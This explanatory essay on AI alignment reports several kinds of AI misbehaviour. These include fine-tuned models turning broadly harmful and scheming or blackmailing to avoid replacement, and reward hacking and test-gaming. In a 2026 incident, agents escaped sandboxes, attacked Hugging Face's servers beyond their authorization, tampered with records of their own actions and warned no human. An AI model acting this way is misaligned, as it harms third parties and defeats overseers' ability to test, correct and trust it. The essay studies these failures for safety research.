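Repairing a hand-written spam rule can have side effects, but nobody expects them to reach unrelated tasks. Training a model on one task can change how it behaves on others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley's group called this *emergent misalignment*.

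The original experiment had two control groups. One group of models learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in the examples had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither group became broadly harmful, so insecure code was not enough by itself. It seemed to matter that the assistant in the examples gave users insecure code they hadn't asked for.

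The size of the effect depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the best-known figure, about 20 percent harmful answers, comes from eight questions that Betley's group selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that the group had registered in advance, the figure was 6 percent. The lower figure is fairer, and it is still high for a model trained only to write bad code.

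Other researchers have reproduced the effect, though not in every case. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, found it in models trained on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly could rob a bank. Slightly wrong advice caused a little more misalignment than absurd advice. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for its own answers and had no bad answers from someone else to imitate.

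Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 models whose weights are public. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the 12 did so with both random seeds, and those were among the largest. Three others became misaligned with one seed but not the other, which is another example of underspecification. Models usually learned to write insecure code well before they started giving harmful answers elsewhere. In five of the seven cases of misalignment, stopping training early would have avoided the problem while keeping at least 90 percent of the coding skill. Still, insecure code may be an unusually weak trigger. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting the same bad advice as code cut harmful answers by about half on average.

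### Why would it spread?

One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a pattern in the model linked to villains. Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns, some of which correspond to ideas people recognise. They compared GPT-4o's patterns before and after fine-tuning and, out of 2.1 million, identified the ten that most strongly controlled the harmful answers. The strongest of these is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. When the researchers strengthened this "toxic persona" pattern in the ordinary model, it gave harmful answers. When they weakened the pattern in the fine-tuned models, harmful answers became less common.

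On their account, a model that has processed a large part of human writing can imitate many kinds of people. Strengthening the pattern for an unpleasant character is an easy way to get better at producing bad advice, but such characters also do other unpleasant things. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related patterns in four other models. They searched a million web documents for text that activates these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

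*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) argues that the fine-tuning mainly wears away earlier safety training. Giordani compared three versions of one model: before safety training, after it, and after further training on insecure code. The first and third gave similar probabilities to a sentence about killing dangerous humans, while the second gave it a much lower one. This fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that models that behaved best at the start tended to deteriorate most. But Wang and colleagues got about as much misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests and therefore had less safety training to wear away.

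Li and colleagues are sceptical of explaining a model's harmful behaviour as a character it has taken on. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how close each of 822 test questions was to the fine-tuning examples. The closer the question, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and data. If the model had simply taken on a villain's character, its answers should be harmful whatever the question. They also tried to repair a model trained on bad medical advice by removing the pattern that insecure code had produced in another copy, but the harmful answers became more frequent.

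These explanations may be partly compatible, since a model could learn to act like a villain only in certain situations, which is roughly what Dubiński and colleagues propose. Developers also can't count on predicting the damage from the data, because the same data doesn't affect every model in the same way. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that broadly the same examples count as harmful across models, but the examples with the most influence differ from model to model.

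Wang and colleagues' success also shows how much developers can learn by looking inside a model. They admit that their case was easy, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and were comparing a model before and after a short period of fine-tuning. Finding an unknown fault in a finished model is harder.

### A repair that hides the fault

Wang and colleagues found that training on a few hundred correct examples was enough to make the insecure-code model behave well again. This seems to fit the usual advice to retrain a faulty model and repeat the audit, though Dubiński and colleagues then showed how such an audit can go wrong.

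Researchers trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Twenty percent were for fish dishes containing poison, and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The trained model gave no harmful answers to the standard questions. It also answered harmlessly when a user said he was bored on a road trip, but when he said he was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were harmful.

Something similar happened when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the mixture, the model gave almost no harmful answers to the usual questions, but 22 percent of its answers were harmful when an instruction asked for them formatted as Python code. In a model first trained on insecure code alone, further training on 10,000 good examples reduced the rate under the same instruction to 0.4 percent, which was still ten times the rate without the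 instruction. They even found the problem in GPT-4.1 models trained on one of Betley's control sets, in which users asked for insecure code for teaching. Those models gave harmful answers about 7 percent of the time when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class.

An auditor who knows about the poisoned fish can ask about fishing trips. An auditor who doesn't know has no particular reason to.

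### When the measure becomes the target

The problems so far could all come from carelessly written training examples. Scores cause a separate problem, which people have known about for much longer. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to collapse once governments use them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

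In the early 2000s, for example, the British government wanted patients to be able to see a family doctor within 48 hours. Some surgeries met the target by refusing to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. In 2005 a woman told the prime minister, Tony Blair, about this on television, and he was surprised.

AI researchers call it *reward hacking* when a program gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a place where it could go in circles and keep hitting the same targets. It scored very well without ever finishing the race.

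Contracts have a similar weakness. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) point out that no employment contract covers every situation, and that a badly chosen reward is incomplete in the same way. Suppose an office pays a cleaner to have all the desks clear by six o'clock. The contract doesn't mention clients' files, but she won't throw them in the bin. She knows what the office would want, and if she did bin them, her employer could dismiss her and a court would be unlikely to accept her reading of the contract. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), which takes up the comparison, notes that a contract covering every contingency would be ideal, but that such contracts end up complex and strange.

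Incomplete instructions are therefore an old problem. People have customs, common sense and courts to fill the gaps, but the boat program had none of them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building AI that can use such outside rules as people do. Language models have made this more realistic, since they learn from a great deal of writing about how people expect each other to behave. A modern chatbot would almost certainly tell you not to throw away the files, but it may not act on that knowledge after being rewarded for clear desks.

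### Does machine learning make Goodhart's law worse?

In the first part of *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano contrasts goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, with goals that are hard to measure, such as preventing crime. Institutions already favour the first kind. He argues that machine learning will widen the gap because it can try an enormous number of strategies and keep whichever ones improve the measurement.

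Suppose one strategy in a thousand lowers reported crime by making crimes harder to report. A police chief who tries ten strategies has about a 1 percent chance of finding one of these. A program that tries 10,000 will almost certainly find one, and will choose it if it lowers reported crime more than honest policing does. The program needs no bad intentions to do this, and the chief may be pleased with the results.

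Governments can use surveys to check for this. Since 1982, British researchers have asked a sample of households which crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told the police. A program that discourages reports will lower the police figures but not the survey's. Christiano expects fixes like this to work for a while. He worries that the system will eventually become too complicated for people to correct without more trial and error, which will need its own measurable goal. Companies would then increasingly make money by manipulating customers, and voters would sense that something was wrong without being able to say what.

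The first half of this argument is convincing, because searching more strategies makes it easier to find a bad one that scores well. The second half is a forecast, and it is less certain because more search also finds more good strategies, and people could use AI to look for tricks as well as to invent them. A lot depends on whether somebody keeps paying for measures that the system can't influence, like the household survey. Governments tend to cut these measures when the official figures look good.

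### Cheating that spreads

Trained models have done something close to learning one narrow bad behaviour and then moving on to a much worse one. People don't usually do this, so we wouldn't expect a receptionist who learns to refuse advance bookings to go on to frame her colleagues. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 on programming problems whose automatic tests contained deliberate mistakes. The model could pass by ending its program before the tests ran or by copying in the expected answers, and its instructions hinted at both. By the end of training it cheated almost every time.

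Jose and Stastny then put the models in unrelated invented situations. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, it could expand its own role at a trading firm by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. The models that had learned to cheat behaved worse overall than before. Models trained on a version of the programming tasks with the loopholes closed did not, so programming practice alone didn't cause the change.

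Researchers at Anthropic reported an odd remedy in 2025. If the training instructions say that cheating is acceptable in this case, the model still learns to cheat, but the bad behaviour spreads much less. Jose and Stastny found the same, although they mention another replication, on other models, that found no measurable benefit. The remedy makes sense by comparison with people, since a locksmith can teach an apprentice to pick locks without teaching him to burgle.

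The researchers also tried excusing reward hacking in advance. Before the training, they had the model learn from about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way of finding flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and stuck to this view when people argued with it. After it learned to cheat, though, it was more misaligned than models that had never learned from the documents, the opposite of what someone would have predicted from interviewing it about its attitudes. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in different runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

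How far cheating spreads seems to depend on the setting. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that learned minor tricks and then found new ones elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that a model which had learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it gave none of the broadly malicious answers that training on bad advice had produced.

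### Foxes and aspirin

Breeders also shape behaviour without designing it. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes from fur farms, choosing only the tamest in each generation. Later generations included foxes with floppy ears and patchy coats, though he had selected only for tameness. (Other scientists have since objected that the foxes' ancestors came from Canadian farms, where some already had unusual coats. Researchers on emergent misalignment are having much the same argument about whether training creates bad behaviour or brings out what was there.)

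Selecting for one trait and getting others with it isn't new. But a developer can fine-tune a model in an afternoon, while a fox breeder waits a year between generations. The side effects can also be harder to notice than floppy ears, because they may appear only when someone mentions a particular subject, such as fishing.

Medicine handles opacity better, because regulators will approve a drug whose workings are partly unknown if trials show that it does more good than harm. An explanation can take decades to find. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and scientists did not work out the main way it relieves pain until 1971. So neither the opacity nor the reliance on tests is specific to AI.

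Much of the method for testing drugs also works for AI models. A drug trial assigns people at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment, and researchers used the same logic in the insecure-code experiment when they trained other models on secure code. Trial organisers have to say in advance what they will measure, and the gap between 20 and 6 percent in Betley's results shows why AI researchers should too. Companies can release a model to a few users first and collect reports of harm, as drug makers do. Testing a model is in some ways easier than testing a drug, because nobody gets hurt and a tester can put a million questions to identical copies overnight.

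A chatbot that answers a million test questions without harm may still give harmful answers. If a trial finds no harm in n cases, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of harm is below about 3/n. That limit is one in 1,000 for a drug trial with 3,000 patients, and three in a million for the chatbot. If the chatbot has 800 million weekly users and each asks one question a week, up to 2,400 of them could get a harmful answer each week.

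The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the ones users will ask, which may not be true for general-purpose models. A drug trial covers a particular illness at a particular dose. Doctors do prescribe drugs for other purposes, but those uses are still medical, whereas people use the same chatbot for wills, headaches and fishing trips. The model with the poisoned fish recipes would have passed a test on general questions. Some models can also apparently distinguish a test from ordinary use, which a drug cannot do.

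One way round this is to approve a system for a single use. A program that looks for tumours in chest X-rays can go through something very like a drug trial, and the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI. Approving single uses doesn't help much with a chatbot whose main attraction is that people can ask it anything.

Frequent new versions are a harder problem. The aspirin in a pharmacy today is the same molecule that Bayer sold in 1899, so the old evidence still counts. Another company can sell its own version if it shows that the tablet delivers the same amount of the drug to the blood at about the same rate. Nobody has an equivalent test for AI models. Two models with the same scores can behave differently, and a little extra training on car maintenance can change a model's advice about money. If a full trial took three years and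 the company released a new model every six months, hardly anyone would still be using the tested model when the trial ended.

Flu vaccines are the closest medical parallel, because manufacturers change them almost every year. Regulators don't require a full new trial each time, because the manufacturing process stays the same and regulators know which part of the vaccine is different. AI developers know what new data they used, but they can't yet say with the same confidence what else it changed in the model. Developers might at least use the distances that Li and colleagues measured to decide which questions to test first after an update. The distances would help less when a customer downloads the model and trains it on data the developer never sees.

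## What changes when a system pursues goals and can tell it is being tested?

Unlike a drug, an AI agent may behave differently during a test, because it works towards a result and may notice that somebody is checking. In this respect it is more like an employee, who may work a little harder when the boss is watching.

### Goals without consciousness

For practical purposes, an AI system is pursuing a goal if it keeps working towards one result and tries another route when the first fails. We can judge this without knowing whether the system feels anything, just as we can predict when a thermostat will turn on the heating without deciding whether it wants anything.

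Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree and give four marks of it. A system has more agency if it can reach a goal without exact instructions, if it affects the world with no person in between, if it acts as though someone built it to achieve a measurable objective, and if it makes decisions that depend on each other over a long period. They call these underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. (This isn't the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues wrote about.)

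Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a student has to think of the search terms, choose the papers, read them and write the summary. A more agentic system needs only the topic. A factory robot may run for weeks without an operator, but it affects only the product in front of it, so they call it autonomous without calling it an agent. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses the same four marks and notes that no definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted.

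### Could AI work against its makers?

Some philosophers and computer scientists think AI differs from every earlier tool, including nuclear reactors, because it could oppose the people who built it. Bostrom argued this in *Superintelligence* (2014), as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *Human Compatible* (2019) and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Their arguments differ in detail but depend on roughly the same five premises.

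For AI to be a special problem in this way, people first have to build systems that plan and act towards goals. They have good reason to, since a manager would rather tell a system to fill a vacancy than approve every email to every applicant. The engineer Eric Drexler objected in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many services, each doing one bounded task, could supply most of the same benefits. He may be right, but AI companies now sell agents, so his point is more useful as advice than as a forecast.

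The argument also requires some of these agents to have goals their developers didn't intend. Bostrom holds that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. Russell compares developers who give a machine a fixed objective to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got it. As critics point out, language models understand what people mean far better than this story suggests. But a model that has been rewarded for clear desks may still throw away the files, even if it understands that people want to keep them.

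The unintended goal must also bring the agent into conflict with people. Russell's example is a robot that fetches coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. An agent also has a reason to acquire money, information and computing power, because they are useful for almost any goal. The usual objection is that these reasons are strong only for an agent whose goal has no limit. Seizing the electricity supply would only delay a robot that has to deliver one coffee by nine o'clock. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the idea on an agent with random desires. He found that it would tend to preserve its desires and keep its options open, but he found no general tendency to preserve itself or gather resources. He concluded that this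 supports Bostrom's argument only weakly.

Russell's proposed remedy is to build machines that are unsure what people want. Suppose an assistant thinks there is an 80 percent chance that booking a flight would leave its owner $10 better off, and a 20 percent chance that it would leave him $20 worse off. If it books at once, the expected gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or $4. If it lets the owner review the booking first and reject a bad one, the expected gain is 0.8 × 10, or $8. The assistant therefore does better by leaving the owner in control. It loses this reason to defer to him if it becomes certain of what he wants, or decides that he is a poor judge of it.

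A bad goal is mainly a problem if people don't notice it in time. Bostrom thinks this could happen, because an agent that understood its situation would have a reason to behave well while it was weak and being tested. He calls the moment when it stops behaving well the treacherous turn. The main objection is that clumsy deceivers will come before skilful ones, so people will catch the clumsy ones and learn from them. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect this to happen.

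Finally, the agent has to be able to win against people, who own the buildings and the power stations, can pass laws, and may have other AI systems helping them. The objection that it couldn't win is a good one for as long as people keep those advantages.

Carlsmith's version has six premises and concerns a catastrophe by 2070. He gave the premises probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, each assuming the earlier ones hold. Their product is about 5 percent, though he later raised his estimate to over 10 percent. Small changes to these probabilities matter a great deal. For example, adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the product to 12 percent.

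### Handing a task to somebody else

A plumber can see pipes behind the wall that the homeowner can't, and would like to finish early. Economists call the homeowner a *principal* and the plumber an *agent*. Principal-agent theory studies the problems that arise when the two have different interests and information. Chan and colleagues use it as a model for AI, with people as the principals.

Employers have therefore always dealt with agents that pursue their own aims, hide bad news and tidy up before an inspection. People have had a long time to work out remedies.

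| What the principal can do | With an employee | With a company | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check beforehand | References; a trial period | Accounts; past contracts | Tests, which the agent may recognise |
| Watch the work | A manager sees some of it | Auditors and inspectors | Record every step, though nobody has time to read it all |
| Reward good work | Pay and promotion | Fees and repeat business | Training scores, which may reward cheating |
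| Punish bad work | Dismissal; prison | Fines; loss of a licence | Retrain it or shut it down |
| Rely on insiders | A colleague may report it | An employee may report it | Other copies may have the same fault |

Monitoring an AI is in one way easier than monitoring an employee, because many models write out their reasoning before they act. However, that reasoning may not include everything that determines a model's answer. Punishment works less well on AI than on people. An employee who is tempted to steal may hold back because she could lose her job and be unable to pay her mortgage, whereas a company that shuts down a model mostly harms itself.

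### Are companies already misaligned?

In 2017 two science fiction writers, Ted Chiang and Charles Stross, argued separately that people who fear misaligned AI should look at companies. Chiang discussed a hypothetical machine that destroys civilisation to grow more strawberries, and said this was how technology companies already behaved. Stross described corporations as a very old and slow kind of AI.

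Companies are a good comparison. People create a company and give it a purpose, but it can outlive all of them. It may pollute a river that most of its employees would prefer to keep clean. It can hide what it knows and resist correction by lobbying for weaker rules. In January 1954, American tobacco companies advertised in more than 400 newspapers, promising to put their customers' health first. In 2006, a federal judge found that they had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking. Companies also have all four of Chan and colleagues' marks, including long-term planning.

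If this is right, misalignment isn't specific to AI, and neither is our difficulty in correcting it. People who think AI is different usually reply that companies are slow. Tobacco companies worked through meetings and memos, which took years and left records that later served as evidence in court. A company also can't quickly make a thousand copies of its best chemist, as a developer can with a model. But copying also helps with repairs, because a developer can replace every copy of a faulty model at once, and nobody can do that with a workforce.

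The better reply is that companies, like rulers, need helpers who can refuse, and these helpers are also exposed to the harm the company causes. A company will have trouble carrying out plans that would kill its own staff and customers, however profitable those plans look. An AI system that did the work itself wouldn't have this limit.

### The car that recognised a test

Volkswagen's emissions cheating shows how much this protection is worth. In 2006, its engineers couldn't make a new diesel engine for the American market meet the limits on nitrogen oxides without spoiling its other selling points, so they wrote software to detect emissions tests. In a laboratory test, a car's wheels turn on rollers while nobody steers. When the software detected that pattern, it turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

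Volkswagen put such software in about 11 million cars. The scheme began to fail after researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable equipment to some diesel cars and measured their emissions on the road. Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations for more than a year. In August 2015, about nine years after the engineers started the scheme, an employee told Californian officials the truth, against his superiors' instructions. The company confessed a few weeks later.

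The cars worked as their makers intended, and engineers and managers were responsible for the deceit. Prosecutors could therefore look for the people behind it, and some of them went to prison. Investigators could also find the instructions in the software.

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can arise without anyone writing instructions for it. Language models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI tests, and they practise on large numbers of artificial tasks. Test scenarios also often contain giveaways, such as a company with no history or a secret document in the first folder the model opens.

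In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow written rules against covert actions, such as keeping relevant information from its user. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and in one experimental run the share of cases where they did so rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. When the researchers altered the reasoning, models behaved better if it included the belief that this was a test and worse if it didn't. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

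Later Anthropic models have posed the same problem. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in about 13 percent of the conversations in its automated audit. When researchers weakened the internal patterns linked to this recognition, misbehaviour increased in some cases. In February 2026, Apollo examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and found nothing flagrantly wrong. But the model's written output showed so much awareness of being evaluated that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

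These figures count only what models write. A model could recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour. The size of the effect on behaviour also varies. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in an invented scenario where it could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The model did so in 55.1 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it stated that it was in a test.

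### What a pass is worth

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a dangerous tendency, and a test exposes it in 90 of them. The other ten pass, along with all 900 safe models. A model that passes therefore has about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, down from 10 percent before the test.

Now suppose the dangerous models recognise the test 80 percent of the time and behave well whenever they do. Eighty of them pass for this reason, and two of the other 20 pass by luck. A passing model now has an 8 percent chance of being dangerous, so we have learned very little from the test. Repeating the test may not help much, because a model that recognised the first version will probably recognise the second.

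A failed test is still informative, at least if the model treated the situation as real. A developer therefore learns more from bad results than from good ones, which is a problem for a company that wants to use good results to justify a release. Outsiders often can't check even the good results. *The AI Agent Index* found that fewer than 10 percent of the systems it covered reported an external safety evaluation.

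The remedy for cheating like Volkswagen's was to test cars on the road, which European regulators have required for new models since 2017. AI developers can do something similar by monitoring real use or building tests from real conversations. Shops test their staff this way with mystery shoppers, which works because staff can't tell them from other customers.

But mystery shoppers can test only for small offences. A bank can use one to find out whether a cashier is rude, but it won't risk ten million dollars to find out whether she would steal it. For the same reason, nobody will give an AI agent real control of a power station to see what it does, and the agent may be able to tell that a simulated one is fake. Exhaust testers never had this problem, since any ordinary drive produced the pollution they were looking for. Covert testing, a familiar remedy, does seem to fail on AI in rare and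 serious cases, though it still works in many common ones.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and away from each other.

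The isolation failed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, inside a service through which OpenAI supplied them with software. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran programs on dozens of its servers and copied some private data before the company shut them out on July 13. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and linked it to the intrusion a day later.

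The incident seems to have started with impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Within hours, agents had found a way to work out the hidden data without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that a scorer would check how they got the data. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on their search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they were worried about, so they could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

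These agents knew they were in a test, but that didn't make them follow the rules. An agent has a reason to follow the rules if it thinks a careful person is watching, but if it thinks a program is marking its work, it has a reason to find out what the program checks. METR found that at least 20 percent of the agents it studied showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent succeeded on a small scale. In the cases METR examined, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they meant to fool people.

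Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some refused to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning and said it wouldn't join. But the agents applied their scruples inconsistently. When one asked the others whether it could send a polite email to the owner of a private dataset, another forbade it because that would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access. The first agent accepted this, and the attack on the servers continued.

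Many agents on the board could see the wrongdoing, and several said so to each other. But when METR searched about 1,300 agents' records for any attempt to warn a human, it found none. Three to six agents considered it. Some reasoned that it wasn't their job, and others that they had no way to do it, though they didn't look for one. Human colleagues don't reliably report wrongdoing either, since it took nine years for an informant to come forward at Volkswagen.

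METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read the records, and let OpenAI remove confidential details. They agreed not to examine the company's safeguards or how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI's own reports on the accident cover both subjects, but they are not independent.

### Bad locks or bad agents?

Some people think OpenAI was simply careless. Newport, in *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?*, blames the company's "sloppiness" and points out that ExploitGym systems are supposed to break into things. The social scientist Hannes Cools, quoted in Governance Intelligence, says that people decided to switch off the safeguards and that the AI followed its instructions. In ndurner's *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, the safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf objects that people who use words like "rogue" are attributing agency to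 a machine, when the real causes were faulty incentives and a sandbox with a way out.

The August reports, published after Newport wrote, gave this view a good deal of support. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, and an internal team noticed that month. On June 27 an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run, and they advised that it could continue. In early July the agents' activity brought down the service that carried their messages. OpenAI repaired it, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the tests on July 7. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

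Negligence explains how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them, but it doesn't explain why they tried to get out. Ordinary software in the same sandbox would have displayed an error message and waited. The first agent to cause trouble, on May 8, was filling in a spreadsheet, not doing a hacking test. It couldn't reach the files it needed, so it tried to break through to them. Newport is right that OpenAI wanted its models to be able to hack, but that doesn't mean OpenAI expected them to break into other people's systems.

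Cools's claim that the AI followed its instructions also fits badly with agents that wrote that they were exceeding those instructions. Higgins (2026) rightly warns in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that METR didn't examine the safeguards. But he also writes that the agents were coordinating as instructed, while METR and OpenAI both say these agents were supposed to work alone.

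On the other reading, training had given the models bad habits. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that some agents had earned rewards by cheating or tampering with the systems around them. Both behaviours, along with serious cases of unauthorised communication, became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. This explains why hundreds of agents made similar choices, and why they kept going after noticing that they shouldn't. The computer scientist Justin Cappos gives a simple version of this reading in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, saying that AI models will use any available means to reach a goal unless someone explicitly trains them not to.

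But a system can be misaligned without rebelling or having a secret purpose like that of Bostrom's machine. The agents pursued a good score, roughly as OpenAI had trained them to, but used means that OpenAI had not allowed. As ndurner puts it, they were misaligned in their means and not in their ends.

The incident gives his argument mixed support. METR had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 66 showed a broader interest in gaining passwords or shared equipment. That looks like the general tendency to seek resources that Bostrom predicted and Gallow doubted. But some agents acted against self-preservation by volunteering for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. One hesitated to give up its large remaining budget, then concluded that the sacrifice was rational.

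The attack also bears on the comparison with corporations. The agents divided up the work, appointed coordinators and invented a way to sign their messages, so within days they had something like an organisation. It was quarrelsome, and agents duplicated each other's work and ignored requests to stop. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent joined in, most of them quickly. A criminal trying to recruit several hundred skilled hackers in a day would have had to persuade each one, and at least a few would probably have gone to the police.

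CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security. Its security measures are mostly familiar, such as stronger isolation, fewer shared passwords and clearer rules about who can stop a run. These measures don't depend on what the intruder wants, and would have made sense if the agents had been human contractors. OpenAI also found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when it gave them the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT.

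That last result is encouraging, but it comes from another test. OpenAI's plan to train models to stop and ask for help when a task is impossible will also depend on tests, since the company will have to check whether the training worked. A sandbox won't behave differently during an inspection, so the company can find out how strong it is by attacking it. But if an agent has worked out that a test checks whether it stops, then stopping at the first impossible task is weaker evidence that the training worked.

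## What changes when AI can replace the people who use and improve it?

Every powerful organisation in history has had people inside it. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Alex Flint argued that AI could produce the first exception, a system that holds lasting power without people as its parts. A court is powerful, but it could not even issue a summons if its clerks and judges stopped working. Google's search engine can answer a question by itself, but it would soon stop if nobody repaired the cables or ran the power stations. The Curiosity rover does some of its work on Mars unaided, but it affects life on Earth only because people study what it sends back.

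Flint thought the possibility of AI replacing the people who use and improve it was reason enough to pay attention to AI, whatever you think about machines having goals. Today's AI doesn't fit his description, because even a model that wrote all its owner's software would still need miners, electricians and chipmakers.

Flint also argues that engineers can improve aeroplanes and plumbing by tinkering with them but can't tinker with human minds, so every organisation contains a part that hardly improves. If AI replaced that part, people could keep improving the whole organisation, and whoever controlled it would gain power quickly. Flint thinks gains in human power have generally made a global catastrophe more likely, but the evidence for this is thin. Nuclear weapons fit the pattern, but sewers and vaccines gave people a great deal of power over disease and made them safer.

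### People who can refuse

The people in a system matter because they can hold back, as they did in Leipzig in 1989. On March 13, 1920, soldiers who supported Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, seized Berlin and declared him chancellor. Workers across Germany went on strike, senior civil servants ignored his orders, and the central bank wouldn't give him any money. Kapp had soldiers and controlled the city, but he gave up after four days.

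One person's doubts can be enough to stop a mistake. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more, and he correctly told his superiors it was a false alarm.

Armed forces have reasons to remove people like Petrov from the process. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders will notice that AI is faster than human operators and perhaps cheaper, and that going without it may look irresponsible. Operations could then become too complicated for anyone to supervise. The paper suggests that each side might be safer if people kept their authority in the enemy's forces as well as its own, and raises the question of whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could leave any room for human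 disobedience. Engineers could make a system wait for confirmation under conditions they had thought of, but Petrov was useful because he faced a situation nobody had planned for.

Refusal to cooperate is not a reliable protection. Flint points out that the people inside a system often can't control it or shut it down, and some of the worst crimes in history had plenty of helpers. German railway staff ran the trains to Auschwitz. Still, a government or company that needs thousands of people has to keep most of them willing, usually by paying them or treating them tolerably.

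### Gradual disempowerment

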